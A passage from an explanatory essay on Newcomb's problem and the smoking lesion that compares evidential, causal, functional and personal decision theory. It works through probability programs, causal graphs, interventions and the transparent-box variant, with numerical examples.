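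The phrase "80% accurate" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that 80% of the Being's predictions of each kind are correct. This is true in the table of runs, where 8 of the 10 one-box predictions and 792 of the 990 two-box predictions were right. It can also mean that the Being correctly predicts the choices of 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. This is false in the table, where he foresaw only 8 of the 206 one-boxers' choices. Nozick's expected-utility argument needs the second meaning, because one of its premises is that if you take only the second box, the Being will almost certainly have predicted that.

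### Drawing the prediction from the choice

A different program builds in the second meaning from the start:

```
1  choice     ← uniform{one, both}
2  prediction ← case choice of
                  one  ↦ one with 4/5, both with 1/5
                  both ↦ both with 4/5, one with 1/5
3  outcome    ← as before
4  OBSERVE(choice = one)    or    OBSERVE(choice = both)
5  RETURN(outcome)
```

Taking one box is worth $8 and taking both is worth $3. The program contains no prior over predictions, so these values don't depend on one. How often the Being predicts one-boxing now depends on how often people do it. If only 1% of choosers take one box, he predicts one-boxing in 20.6% of games, but one-boxers still find a full box four times in five.

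With uniform draws, the noisy OBSERVE and this program give the same posteriors, and therefore the same $8 and $3. The posteriors differ when q is not one half. With a uniform choice, the noisy OBSERVE is equivalent to drawing the prediction first, with probability q, and then drawing the choice as an 80% copy of it. The program above instead draws the choice first and copies it to the prediction, so it needs no constraint to make the Being accurate. An ordinary random process can therefore describe such a predictor if the choice is drawn first, although Di Lavore and Román, in their 2023 paper, motivate partial Markov categories by the need to impose afterwards that the prediction very likely matches the act.

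That proviso is formally acceptable, because a line that draws one variable from another records how their probabilities are related, and the events can have happened in either order. It will still bother a two-boxer, since the Being goes first in the story.

### No link at all

A two-boxer evaluates the acts with a shorter program:

```
1  prediction ← one with probability q, both with probability 1 − q
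2  choice     ← uniform{one, both}
3  outcome    ← as before
4  OBSERVE(choice = one)    or    OBSERVE(choice = both)
5  RETURN(outcome)
```

No line of the program connects the two variables, so observing the choice does not change the probability of either prediction. Taking one box is worth 10q, and taking two is worth 11q + (1 − q) = 10q + 1. Taking two boxes is therefore worth exactly $1 more for every value of q, which is the dominance argument written as a program.

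This program describes the Being incorrectly. In the program, his prediction matches the choice only half the time, whatever q is, but everyone agrees that he does much better than that. A two-boxer therefore needs two programs, one to represent what she believes about the Being and one to work out what her acts would bring about. The second program resembles the case of the flatmate who packs the umbrella every morning.

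For a two-boxer, q is her credence, when she chooses, that the Being has predicted one-boxing. Suppose that she accepts the 80% record and is practically certain that she will take both boxes. Then q is about 0.2, and she values two boxes at $3 and one box at $2. A one-boxer values the same acts at $3 and $8. They agree about how much she should expect to get, but disagree about what she would have had if she had left the dollar behind.

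Nozick makes the same point against the many correspondents who treated the dominance argument as an attempt to outwit the predictor. He writes that a proponent of the argument "does believe he will end up with only $1,000" and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Several proponents complained that rational people would do worse than irrational ones, but did not change their minds.

### Two camps, two games

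The choice-first program and the unlinked program correspond closely to an analysis by David Wolpert and Gregory Benford. *The lesson of Newcomb's paradox* (2013) argues that one-boxers and two-boxers fix different conditional distributions and so play different games. The preprint, *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), works this out for two characters, Fearful, who takes one box, and Realist, who takes both.

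Write g for the prediction and y for the choice. The rules of probability allow us to split their joint distribution in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y) = P(y | g) · P(g).

Fearful uses the first split. The Being sets P(g | y), which is his accuracy, and you set P(y). If he is perfectly accurate, your best P(y) gives probability 1 to taking one box, which earns you $1 million. Realist uses the second split. The Being sets P(g), and you set P(y | g), which has to be the same for every g because you cannot see the prediction. Your best P(y | g) then gives probability 1 to taking both boxes, whatever P(g) is.

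Wolpert and Benford prove that, in general, the two games cannot be played at once. Let α be the Being's accuracy and z the probability that you take both boxes. Among his two-box predictions, the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing is αz / ((1 − α)(1 − z)). Among his one-box predictions, it is (1 − α)z / (α(1 − z)). Realist's independence requires these ratios to be equal, so α² must equal (1 − α)², which holds only for α = 1/2. At an accuracy of 80% and z = 1/2, for instance, the ratios are 4 and 1/4. At accuracies other than 1/2, the games are compatible only if z is 0 or 1, meaning that you are certain to take one box or certain to take both.

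They conclude that Newcomb's question "is not properly posed", and that it has a unique correct answer once the game is specified. They also call the Being's perfect accuracy a red herring. The incompatibility doesn't require perfect accuracy, since it arises at any accuracy other than one half. But the claim is wrong if it means that accuracy never affects the answer, because in Fearful's game with the small prizes, taking both boxes is better when the Being's accuracy is below 55%.

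The argument has a gap because the proof makes an exception for the cases in which z is 0 or 1, where the two descriptions no longer conflict. These are the cases that matter, since Newcomb's problem is about whether to take one box or both, and Nozick's Being leaves the second box empty for anyone he expects to randomise. If you are certain to take both boxes and the Being is 80% accurate, Fearful and Realist can accept the same joint distribution, in which you take both boxes and the Being has predicted this with probability 0.8. They still disagree about whether he would have predicted differently if you had chosen differently, and a distribution over his predictions and your choices does not determine the answer.

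Wolpert and Benford say their solution needs no concept of causality. But saying that you "set" one distribution while another stays fixed looks very much like saying what your act can influence. A follow-up paper, *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*, accepts much of their diagnosis and attributes the trouble to missing causal information. According to its abstract, which *New publication in Synthese* reproduces, the paper also offers "a crucial correction to their formal proof".

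A two-boxer may deny that the information is missing. In the story, the Being finishes before you choose, and according to a note in the preprint, conventional game theory could express Fearful's game only by having you move first. The version with the extraterrestrial student who measures brains fits neither game. An earlier state of your brain leads both to his prediction and to your choice, so the two are correlated, contrary to what Realist assumes. But your choice does not produce the prediction, whereas in Fearful's game it does. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about this version too, even though it leaves little doubt about what influences what.

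Wolpert and Benford also claim that nothing changes if the prediction comes after the choice. In the extreme case, the Being watches what you take and then fills the second box based on what it saw. Their mathematics has no variable for time, so it treats this case the same as the original. The order does matter in causal decision theory, which recommends taking one box here because the act now causes the contents of the box. One of Gardner's correspondents, Robert Heppe, had already called the problem "isomorphic with one in which the human moves first and openly". Nozick replied that anyone who draws such a parallel has to explain why the original case seems so much less clear, without that explanation itself giving a reason to decide the two cases differently.

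### What a two-boxer would strike out

A two-boxer can accept OBSERVE(prediction = choice) as a summary of the Being's record, but she rejects using OBSERVE(choice = one) to find out what one-boxing is worth. That line selects the runs in which somebody took one box, and most of those runs had a full box from the start. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, likewise complained that one-boxers compute the average payoffs of two groups of people when they should compare the two payoffs open to one person.

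Nozick's reason for rejecting the independence rule can be written in the same language. A man knows that his father is either S or T. Only S carried a gene that inclines people towards scholarship and causes a disease that kills them in their thirties. The man is choosing between academic life and professional baseball, and he would somewhat prefer academic life whether or not he has the gene. Suppose escaping the disease is worth 10 to him and an academic career 1.

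```
1  father ← uniform{S, T}
2  career ← case father of
              S ↦ academic with 4/5, baseball with 1/5
              T ↦ academic with 1/5, baseball with 4/5
3  value  ← (10 if father = T, otherwise 0) + (1 if career = academic)
4  OBSERVE(career = baseball)    or    OBSERVE(career = academic)
5  RETURN(value)
```

Baseball is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and academic life is worth 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3. These equal the values of taking one box and two boxes, because if we rename T as a one-box prediction and baseball as taking one box, we get the program in which the choice is an 80% copy of the prediction. Yet choosing baseball in order to have had a different father is, in Nozick's words, "perfectly wild". He concludes that an act must influence a state, and that changing our estimate of the state is not enough.

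He acknowledges that whatever makes one case clear and the other difficult might also be a reason to decide them differently. But the two programs are identical except for their labels, so a one-boxer who finds the career reasoning absurd has to name a difference between the stories that is not in the programs.

One candidate is what the man already knows about himself. If he can feel how strongly scholarship attracts him, he may learn nothing further about the gene from his decision, just as the commuter learned nothing about rain from her umbrella once she had seen the sky. The same reply would work for the boxes only if people could detect in themselves whatever the Being measures. If the Being predicts just as well among people who feel the same pull towards taking one box, their choice is still evidence about the second box's contents.

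## Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion as causal models

A sampling program fixes the probability of every combination of prediction and choice, but not what would happen to the prediction if someone changed the choice. Causal models add this information as arrows from causes to effects.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from X to Y if X directly influences Y. The arrows never form a cycle. The variables with arrows into Y are called the parents of Y. For each variable, the model gives a probability distribution conditional on the values of that variable's parents.

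Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes these rules as equations. His running example is the smoking lesion, in which a gene inclines people to smoke and also raises their risk of cancer:

```
gene     := f1(e1)
smoking  := f2(gene, e2)
cancer   := f3(gene, smoking, e3)
utility  := f4(smoking, cancer, e4)
```

The sign := means that the variables on the right cause the one on the left. Each e term stands for everything outside the model that affects its variable, such as the parents' genes for e1. The e terms must be independent of one another, so if some further factor affects both smoking and cancer, the modeller must add it as a separate variable.

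An intervention, written do(smoking = yes), changes the model in three steps:

1. Delete the equation for smoking.
2. Write "yes" wherever smoking appears in the other equations.
3. Work out the remaining variables as before, with the same e terms.

On the graph, intervening on smoking erases the arrows into it and keeps the arrows out of it. The gene is unaffected because smoking does not appear in its equation. Conditioning on smoking, by contrast, leaves every equation in place and excludes nonsmokers, so carriers of the gene make up a larger share of those who remain.

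### Newcomb's problem with a disposition

Suppose that the Being examines people's brains and finds a disposition to take one box or both. The disposition causes both his prediction and the eventual choice:

```
disposition --> prediction --> payoff
disposition --> choice     --> payoff
```

Half the choosers have each disposition. The Being reads it without error, but people act on it only four times in five. With the small prizes of $1 and $10, the possibilities are:

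| Disposition | Prediction | Choice | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | One | 0.4 | $10 |
| One | One | Both | 0.1 | $11 |
| Both | Both | One | 0.1 | $0 |
| Both | Both | Both | 0.4 | $1 |

The second box is full for 80% of the people who take one box and 20% of those who take both. EDT therefore values taking one box at $8 and taking both at $3, as it did with the 80% predictor.

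To compute do(choice = one), we erase the arrow from disposition to choice. This doesn't change the disposition or the prediction, so the second box is still full with probability 1/2, and taking one box is worth 0.5 × $10 + 0.5 × $0 = $5. For do(choice = both), the value is 0.5 × $11 + 0.5 × $1 = $6. If a fraction r of people have the one-box disposition, the values in dollars are 10r and 10r + 1, so taking both boxes is worth more by exactly the small prize for any r.

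With a causal graph, a two-boxer can use one model both to represent the Being's record and to value her acts, so she no longer needs a separate program for each. To value an act, she intervenes on it in the graph, which removes its link to the Being's prediction.

### One distribution, several graphs

The joint probabilities of prediction and choice in the table are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Other graphs give the same four numbers. In one, the choice causes the prediction, as it would if the Being watched people choose and then filled the box. In another, the prediction causes the choice, as it would if the Being nudged people towards what he had predicted.

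| Graph | Full box after do(one) | Full box after do(both) | One box is worth | Two boxes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition causes both | 50% | 50% | $5 | $6 |
| Choice causes prediction | 80% | 20% | $8 | $3 |
| Prediction causes choice | 50% | 50% | $5 | $6 |

EDT gives $8 and $3 in every row, since conditioning uses only the joint distribution. CDT also needs the arrows. We could not determine which row we were in even from a complete record of the Being's past predictions.

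Di Lavore and Román leave interventions to later work, but point to research by Bart Jacobs, Aleks Kissinger and Fabio Zanasi, who add them to string diagrams. In these diagrams, boxes stand for random processes and wires carry values between them. "Surgery" removes the box that produces a variable, discards whatever fed into it and puts in a new source with no inputs. The equivalent in a sampling program is to replace a line. Here is the disposition model:

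```
1  disposition ← uniform{one, both}
2  prediction  ← disposition
3  choice      ← disposition with 4/5, the other with 1/5
```

Surgery on the choice replaces line 3 with choice ← uniform{one, both}. If we then observe that the choice is "one", the second box is full with probability 1/2, so the expected payoff is $5, the same as under CDT.

Surgery works on the text of the program, so two programs with the same distribution can give different results after it. The program that draws the choice first and copies it to the prediction has the same four probabilities as this one. But its line for the choice is already a uniform draw, so surgery leaves it unchanged and one box is still worth $8. The interchange axiom and the ordinary rules of probability let us rewrite a program freely as long as the distribution stays the same. To intervene, we have to give up some of that freedom and require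 each line to draw an effect from its causes.

### The smoking lesion

In the version of the smoking lesion that Di Lavore and Román use, smoking is worth 1 and dying of cancer is worth −1000, so smoking with cancer is worth −999 and refraining without cancer is worth 0. Assume that half the people carry the gene, that carriers smoke with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, and that the gene causes cancer in every carrier and nothing else causes it.

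| Out of 100 people | Smoke | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers (cancer) | 40 | 10 |
| Others (no cancer) | 10 | 40 |

Of the 50 smokers, 40 have the gene. EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−999) + 0.2 × 1 = −799 and refraining at 0.2 × (−1000) + 0.8 × 0 = −200, so it recommends refraining.

Intervening on smoking leaves the probability of having the gene at its overall rate of 0.5. Smoking then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−999) + 0.5 × 1 = −499, and refraining has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−1000) = −500. CDT therefore recommends smoking by a margin of 1, the value of the pleasure.

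Like Nozick's choice between baseball and academic life, the smoking lesion involves the same calculation as Newcomb's problem, with different labels and prizes. But people who disagree about Newcomb's problem mostly agree that the person in the smoking lesion should smoke, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who denies it. Defenders of EDT therefore usually try to show that EDT, properly applied, also recommends smoking.

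### The tickle defence

The best-known attempt, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, starts from how a gene could get someone to light a cigarette. Presumably it gives her a desire to smoke, and she can feel that desire, or "tickle", before she decides. The graph gains a node:

```
gene --> desire --> smoking
gene --> cancer
```

Let 90% of carriers and 10% of others feel the desire. People who feel it smoke with probability 7/8, and people who do not feel it smoke with probability 1/8. These figures keep the earlier smoking rates of 0.8 and 0.2. In a population of 1,600:

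| Desire | Act | People | Carriers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt | Smoke | 700 | 630 (90%) |
| Felt | Refrain | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Not felt | Smoke | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Not felt | Refrain | 700 | 70 (10%) |

Someone who feels the desire already has a 90% chance of carrying the gene, and her act does not change that probability. EDT gives −899 for smoking and −900 for refraining. For someone without the desire, the values are −99 and −100. In both cases EDT now favours smoking by 1, as CDT does. The defence works as it did for the commuter, whose umbrella gave no further evidence about rain once she had looked at the sky.

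The tickle defense works only if the gene influences smoking solely through the desire. Suppose that among people who feel the desire, carriers smoke with probability 0.9 and others with probability 0.6. Then 93% of the smokers in this group are carriers, against 69% of the abstainers, and EDT's values are about −930 for smoking and −692 for refraining. Because cancer is a thousand times as bad as smoking is good, EDT recommends refraining whenever smoking raises the probability of the gene by more than 0.001. The agent also has to know how strong her desire is, since a vague impression of it leaves some of the correlation between smoking and the gene in place.

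Neal objects on different grounds that the defence may be too clever. Few people who think the person should smoke have gone through this reasoning, and he suspects that they are applying CDT intuitively and that the tickle is an afterthought. His suspicion is a guess about psychology, and EDT could give the right answer for reasons most people never consider. Arif Ahmed, the most prominent recent defender of EDT, concludes more usefully that an agent who can detect the tickle is not in a case that tests EDT against CDT.

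### A gene that affects the decision rule

To get a real test, Neal has the gene influence people in a way they cannot feel. In his story, everybody wants to smoke and believes that smoking and cancer are correlated without one causing the other. Some people smoke anyway and others abstain. The correlation does not exist at first, but research later establishes that it now does. A randomised trial confirms that smoking does no harm, and interviews find no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and abstainers. The remaining explanation is that the gene affects which decision rule people follow.

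With the same rates as before, EDT again assigns −799 to smoking and −200 to refraining, so it recommends refraining. Neal thinks the person should still smoke because, as in the original story, her decision has no effect on the gene.

Ahmed and Eells had both considered such a gene and dismissed it. Ahmed argues that a realistic gene would also promote smoking among people who have never heard of the correlation. EDT and CDT agree for these people, so the gene could not work by influencing which theory they follow. This is right about a realistic gene, but Neal's story stipulates that everybody has heard of the correlation. Eells argues that a rational agent follows the correct rule whether or not she has the gene. Neal replies that this assumes nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, which is hard to believe after fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem.

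Sjölander's model makes the disputed step explicit by adding a variable D for the decision theory an agent follows and a variable M for her beliefs about the world. D and M determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT, so if everyone followed one of those theories, the gene could affect smoking only through D or M. Sjölander omits the arrows from the gene to D and M as a reasonable assumption, but notes that a modeller may add them. Neal's story adds the arrow from the gene to D.

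A defender of EDT might look for another tickle here in the agent's awareness that she is reasoning evidentially, which should give her some evidence about her genes before she acts. But Ahmed himself, writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, describes agents who share a chancy process of deliberation and learn its outcome only by deciding, since neither their initial desires nor their passing inclinations reveal it. If the gene works on a process like that, no earlier feeling can serve as the tickle.

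In a second argument, Neal supposes that the agent can pay a small sum to learn whether she has the gene. Once she knows, her choice gives no further evidence about the gene, and both CDT and EDT recommend smoking. Under CDT, there is no point in paying for information that will not change what she does. Neal writes that EDT seems to recommend paying and then smoking whatever the result, which he finds clearly irrational.

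Whether EDT recommends this depends on how far her deliberation has gone. If her credence in the gene is still 1/2, buying the test and then smoking is worth −499 minus the fee, while refraining without the test is worth −200, so EDT recommends avoiding the test. If she is already practically certain that she would otherwise refrain, her credence in the gene is about 0.2. Testing and smoking is then worth −199 minus the fee, so EDT recommends paying any fee below 1. Both answers are awkward for EDT. Ahmed accepts the general pattern. He holds that an agent faces a different problem once she learns the answer, and that assuming only causal information matters would beg the question against EDT.

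### Which node to set

CDT, as described so far, intervenes on the act. Several of its rivals keep the graph and the do-operator but intervene on a different variable, or deny that modeling a deliberate choice requires an intervention.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced. On their account, the rule for maximising expected utility stays the same, and the difference lies in whether we condition on an event, such as smoking, or on an action that brings the event about from outside its usual causes. An agent who sees her choice as one more product of her genes should use the ordinary conditional probabilities, while one who sees it as an intervention should use the altered graph.

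This turns a question about rationality into one about what causes the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, the setup already settles that question. The Being has a good record of predicting people who deliberated, many of whom presumably felt free, so deliberation does not cut the arrow from disposition to choice. Someone who believes that her own choice literally cuts it should expect the Being to be right about her only by luck. A causal decision theorist can avoid that belief by treating the cut as a way of calculating, but she still has to give defenders of EDT a reason for calculating that way.

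Wolfgang Spohn moves the decision to before the prediction. He argued in 2011 that a causal decision theorist should take one box, because considering the question only brings out a view that the chooser already held. The Being responds to that view, which also produces the act. If we treat the disposition in the earlier graph as this latent decision and set it by hand, the result is very different from setting the act:

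| Set by hand | To "one" | To "both" |
|---|---|---|
| The act | $5 | $6 |
| The disposition | $10.20 | $0.80 |

The odd cents appear because people in this model act against their disposition one time in five. Both rows use the same graph and the same do-operator. Neal objects that Spohn's position conflicts with the common-sense idea that people can reconsider and reach a new conclusion. If they often do so after the boxes are filled, the latent decision is not the one that counts.

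Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, intervenes on the output of the agent's decision procedure, which it treats as something like a mathematical function that can run in more than one place. If the Being predicts by running a model of her procedure, arrows go from the output to both his prediction and her act. If the model is right 80% of the time, setting the output to "one" is worth $8 and setting it to "both" is worth $3. In the smoking lesion, no arrow goes from her procedure to her genes, so FDT values smoking at −499 and abstaining at −500, and recommends smoking. The recommendation holds even when the gene affects the procedure, because the intervention erases the arrows into the output.

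FDT thus gives EDT's answer to Newcomb's problem and CDT's answer to the smoking lesion, a combination many people find attractive. However, the graph is difficult to draw. A function's output is mathematically necessary, so it is unclear what would have been different if it had returned another value. It is also not always clear which things count as running the same procedure. If a Being predicts from people's home town and height, he runs no model of anyone, so FDT seems to have no arrow from the output of the agent's decision procedure to the prediction, however accurate he is.

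### Intervening on a whole decision theory

Sjölander complains that philosophers claim one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. He defines three theories, each in terms of the agent's own model of the world:

- EDT picks the act with the highest average utility among the people who perform it.
- CDT picks the act with the highest average utility if everyone in the population were made to perform it.
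- Personal decision theory (PDT), his own proposal, picks the act that would be best for this particular agent.

He then imagines a policy-maker who can set everyone's decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory gives the highest average utility. The policy-maker intervenes on D rather than on the act.

The main results assume that agents have correct models of whatever their theory requires them to know, and that a theory affects utility only through the act it recommends. Under these assumptions, EDT and CDT each prescribe a single act for the whole population, CDT does at least as well as EDT, and PDT does at least as well as any theory. For example, suppose 70% of people are better off smoking and 30% are better off abstaining, with utility 1 for the better option and 0 for the worse. CDT tells everyone to smoke, which gives an average utility of 0.7, while PDT recommends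 whichever option is better for each person, which gives an average of 1.

PDT's success depends heavily on the first assumption. A PDT agent with a correct model knows for certain how each act would turn out for her, while a CDT agent knows only the averages. Most causal decision theorists would say that an agent should use everything she knows about herself, so PDT with partial knowledge looks much like CDT as they already understand it. Sjölander suspects that some authors have read CDT this way without saying so.

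In Newcomb's problem the second assumption fails, because the Being may respond to the decision theory itself. Sjölander's graph has arrows from D to the act and from D to the prediction. It has no arrow between the act and the prediction, since the prediction comes earlier and the agent does not know what it is. Write x for the small prize and z for the large one. If everyone followed theory d, the average payoff would be

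x · P(take both under d) + z · (1 − P(predicted to take both under d)).

CDT and PDT agents take both boxes. (One sentence in the paper has "EDT" in place of "PDT" here, but the equation below it is correct.) EDT agents take only one if the probability of a two-box prediction is more than x/z higher for two-boxers than for one-boxers. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction. Sjölander also assumes that the Being is equally likely to predict two-boxing under any two theories that prescribe the same act. CDT then beats EDT if Δ is less than x/z, and EDT wins if Δ is greater.

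| Small prizes, x/z = 0.1 | Everyone follows EDT | Everyone follows CDT |
|---|---|---|
| The Being reads the theory: he predicts "both" for 20% under EDT and 80% under CDT (Δ = 0.6) | $8 | $3 |
| The Being reads only age, sex and education: he predicts "both" for 50% either way (Δ = 0) | $5 | $6 |

With Nozick's prizes, Δ need only exceed 0.001 for EDT to win.

The table contains the same sums that one-boxers and two-boxers have always cited, but which pair applies now depends on a causal fact about the Being. This is progress in stating the problem, but a two-boxer can accept the whole analysis. She may agree that a teacher should bring up children to follow EDT if predictors will later examine them, since the teaching comes before the prediction and causes it. But by the time she faces the boxes, her upbringing is over, and she is no longer deciding which theory someone should be taught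 to follow.

### Predicting from ordinary facts about people

Sjölander leaves Δ as a free parameter, while Neal asks how a predictor could work. Neal argues that people are confused about Newcomb's problem because they never answer that question. He wants scenarios without aliens, partly to meet a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who asked for one fully described case in which a rational person could have the required beliefs.

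Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by facts such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how large their brains are. He learns how often people in each category take one box by running sham versions of the experiment, which requires money and a willingness to deceive the participants. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If he predicts the majority choice in each category, he is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. He can make the two rates equal, at 77%, by sometimes predicting at random. That is well above the 50.05% break-even point for Nozick's prizes, so even this crude method is accurate enough for the theories to give different answers.

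Neal's definition of a valid Newcomb problem also requires that nothing a participant knows about herself changes her probability that the prediction is right, given the act she chooses. This condition rules out tickles. If she knows her category and how the predictor treats it, she knows the odds on the second box before she chooses, and EDT agrees with CDT. If she does not know her category, the condition holds exactly.

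Real people know much about themselves that a predictor does not, and Neal calculates how much this matters in simplified cases. If the predictor is 70% accurate overall, a participant who knows that she has a private trait shared by 20% of people should put its accuracy in her own case at about 56%. This violates the condition, though 56% is still high enough for EDT to recommend one box. The condition holds when her prior beliefs are the same for all the categories. Neal concedes that whether anyone could meet the condition in practice is an empirical question, and claims only that such a case is easy to imagine.

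In these cases he thinks it rational to take both boxes, and he builds up to that verdict through an "impersonal" version of the problem. The predictor makes one prediction for a whole city. He fills everyone's second box if most residents would take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. Someone who considers herself typical and starts with even odds should conclude, on taking one box, that the boxes are full with probability

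(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

EDT therefore recommends one box. But in any given city, either everyone's second box is full or everyone's is empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers there. The one-boxers' common taunt against two-boxers, "Why ain'cha rich?", fails in this case.

One-boxers do better on average if we compare across cities. If there are equal numbers of one-boxing and two-boxing cities of the same size, most one-boxers live where the boxes are full, so they average $800,000, while two-boxers average $201,000. Neal notes the same effect for groups of players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and answers that nobody can choose which group she belongs to. An evidential theorist never claimed that she could. She is asking which city she should now expect to be in, and she cannot work that out by comparing players within a city.

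Neal argues that in the standard problem, an agent who knew every causal link between her choice and the prediction would see that taking both boxes was best, just as in the smoking lesion. Since this is true whatever the links are, he concludes that taking both boxes is also best when she does not know them. Ahmed's reply about the test applies again, and someone who accepts it will not move from the first judgement to the second. Neal attributes such people's resistance to a kind of magical thinking that uncertainty encourages. He cites an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky in which 65% of 40 participants took one box after being told about a program that did not exist. This may explain why some people take one box, but it has no bearing on whether Ahmed's argument is sound.

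Neal's voting example is a harder case for EDT. A liberal voter is tolerant, which made her liberal, and conscientious, which makes most people conservative. She thinks other conscientious people decide whether to vote in the same way she does. If she votes, she should expect a higher turnout among conscientious people, most of whom oppose her candidate. EDT therefore recommends that she stay at home. CDT probably recommends the same to a purely selfish voter, but only because voting takes time and her vote is unlikely to matter.

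### Predicting by simulation

Neal believes that a predictor cannot reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99% by sorting people into categories. Some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory happens to surface or a pencil happens to break, and the predictor could foresee that only by simulating their thoughts and surroundings in detail. He also assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in what its parts do and not in what they are made of. On that view the simulated participant is conscious, and the person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation.

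In that case CDT recommends taking one box. If she is the original, leaving the small prize costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the second box. With even odds, taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, and it remains better as long as she has more than about a 0.1% chance of being the simulation. The causal graph again has an arrow from choice to prediction, because one of the two positions she might be in is causally upstream of the boxes' contents.

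CDT recommends one box here only if the simulation cares about the original's money. A simulation that cared only about itself would gain nothing from either act, and CDT would again recommend two boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, since the chooser is never sure whether she is the simulation or the original. He also accepts that this uncertainty may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, in which case he would say that no valid version can have near-perfect prediction. If the simulation were not conscious, he would treat it like prediction from categories and take both boxes. FDT would still recommend one box, because its recommendation depends on how many times the procedure runs, regardless of whether any run is conscious.

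If the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, a participant can do slightly better than always taking one box by taking both with a small probability t. The predictor leaves the second box empty only if at least two of the three simulations take both, which has a probability of about 3t². Her expected gain is therefore about 1,000t − 3,000,000t², which is greatest at t = 1/6,000. Sjölander reaches the same condition in general form: at the best random policy, a small increase in the probability of two-boxing raises the probability of a two-box prediction at the rate x/z. In Neal's case the gain is eight cents on a million dollars, and Nozick's penalty for randomising would eliminate it.

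## Transparent Newcomb and what the agent has already seen

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, so she knows before she decides what the Being predicted. In every version so far, she has had to choose without knowing what is in the second box.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) traces transparent Newcomb to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), an early statement of CDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) credits Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Both credits may be right, because writers have given the Being two different rules. Under the simple rule, he fills the second box if he predicts that the agent will take only that box. Under the conditional rule, which Drescher uses, he fills it if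 he predicts that she would take only that box if she saw it full. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, combines the conditional rule with Nozick's prizes and a Being who is right about 99% of the time.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most common view is that an agent who sees the million should take both boxes. They disagree with this view.

### The missing observation

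Di Lavore and Román (2023) conclude, "perhaps surprisingly", that EDT still recommends taking one box in the transparent problem. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that EDT recommends taking both.

The difference comes from what each analysis conditions on. In Di Lavore and Román's general scheme, the agent's node takes part of the environment as input and outputs an act. To evaluate an act, they condition on the node outputting it and on any constraint in the story, such as the Being's accuracy, but not on the node's input. The agent in their model can see the box, but the calculation averages over everything she might have seen.

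The $1 and $10 program needs one extra line to include the sight of a full box:

```
1  prediction ← uniform{one, both}
2  choice     ← uniform{one, both}
3  OBSERVE that prediction and choice match (exactly, or with the 80% noise)
4  OBSERVE(prediction = one)              she sees a full box
5  OBSERVE(choice = one)    or    OBSERVE(choice = both)
```

| Left after line, as (prediction, choice) | Perfect Being | 80% Being |
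|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/4 (one, one) + 1/4 (both, both) | 1/5 (one, one) + 1/20 (one, both) + 1/20 (both, one) + 1/5 (both, both) |
| 4 | 1/4 (one, one) | 1/5 (one, one) + 1/20 (one, both) |
| 5, observing "one" | 1/4, paying $10 | 1/5, paying $10 |
| 5, observing "both" | nothing | 1/20, paying $11 |

With the 80% Being, rescaling gives $10 for certain from one box and $11 for certain from both, so EDT takes both. If she had seen an empty box, she would get $0 from one box and $1 from both, and EDT would again take both. The Being's accuracy affects only how rare each case is, and rescaling cancels that, so the payoffs would be the same with a Being who errs once in a million games. Once she knows the prediction, her act is no longer evidence about it, so EDT agrees with CDT.

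Without line 4, the program is the same as the one for the opaque boxes, with the same $8 and $3. Taking one box then comes out best whatever she sees, so she would leave the dollar even when she can see that the other box is empty. EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, but this calculation omits what she has seen, which is the only thing that distinguishes the transparent problem from the original.

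### When the Being cannot be wrong

If the Being predicts perfectly, observing a full box and a choice of both has probability zero, so there is no posterior. Di Lavore and colleagues define rescaling so that it returns a special "no result" value in this case. In the diagrams of Di Lavore and Román, a rescaled version always exists but is unique only if the probability of failure is below 1. Here that probability is 1, so any distribution over payoffs would qualify. EDT values taking one box at $10 and assigns no value to taking both. This doesn't amount to a recommendation to take one box, because an undefined value can't be compared with $10.

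The story assumes both that the Being cannot be wrong and that the agent can take both boxes even when the $10 box is full. These assumptions conflict, because taking both would make the Being wrong. A causal decision theorist can still treat the act as an intervention and calculate $11 for taking both boxes and $10 for taking one, but the perfect Being has made a mistake in the case where she gets $11. She has to read "perfect" as meaning that the Being's prediction will in fact be correct, though it would have been wrong had she acted differently.

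We could fill the gap by taking a limit, but the answer depends on which certainty we relax. If we relax only the Being's accuracy, EDT recommends both boxes at every accuracy short of 100%, so perhaps it should at 100% too. Now suppose the agent may also misread a full box as empty, or an empty one as full, with some small probability. If she takes both boxes after seeing what looks like a full one, either the Being made an error or she did.

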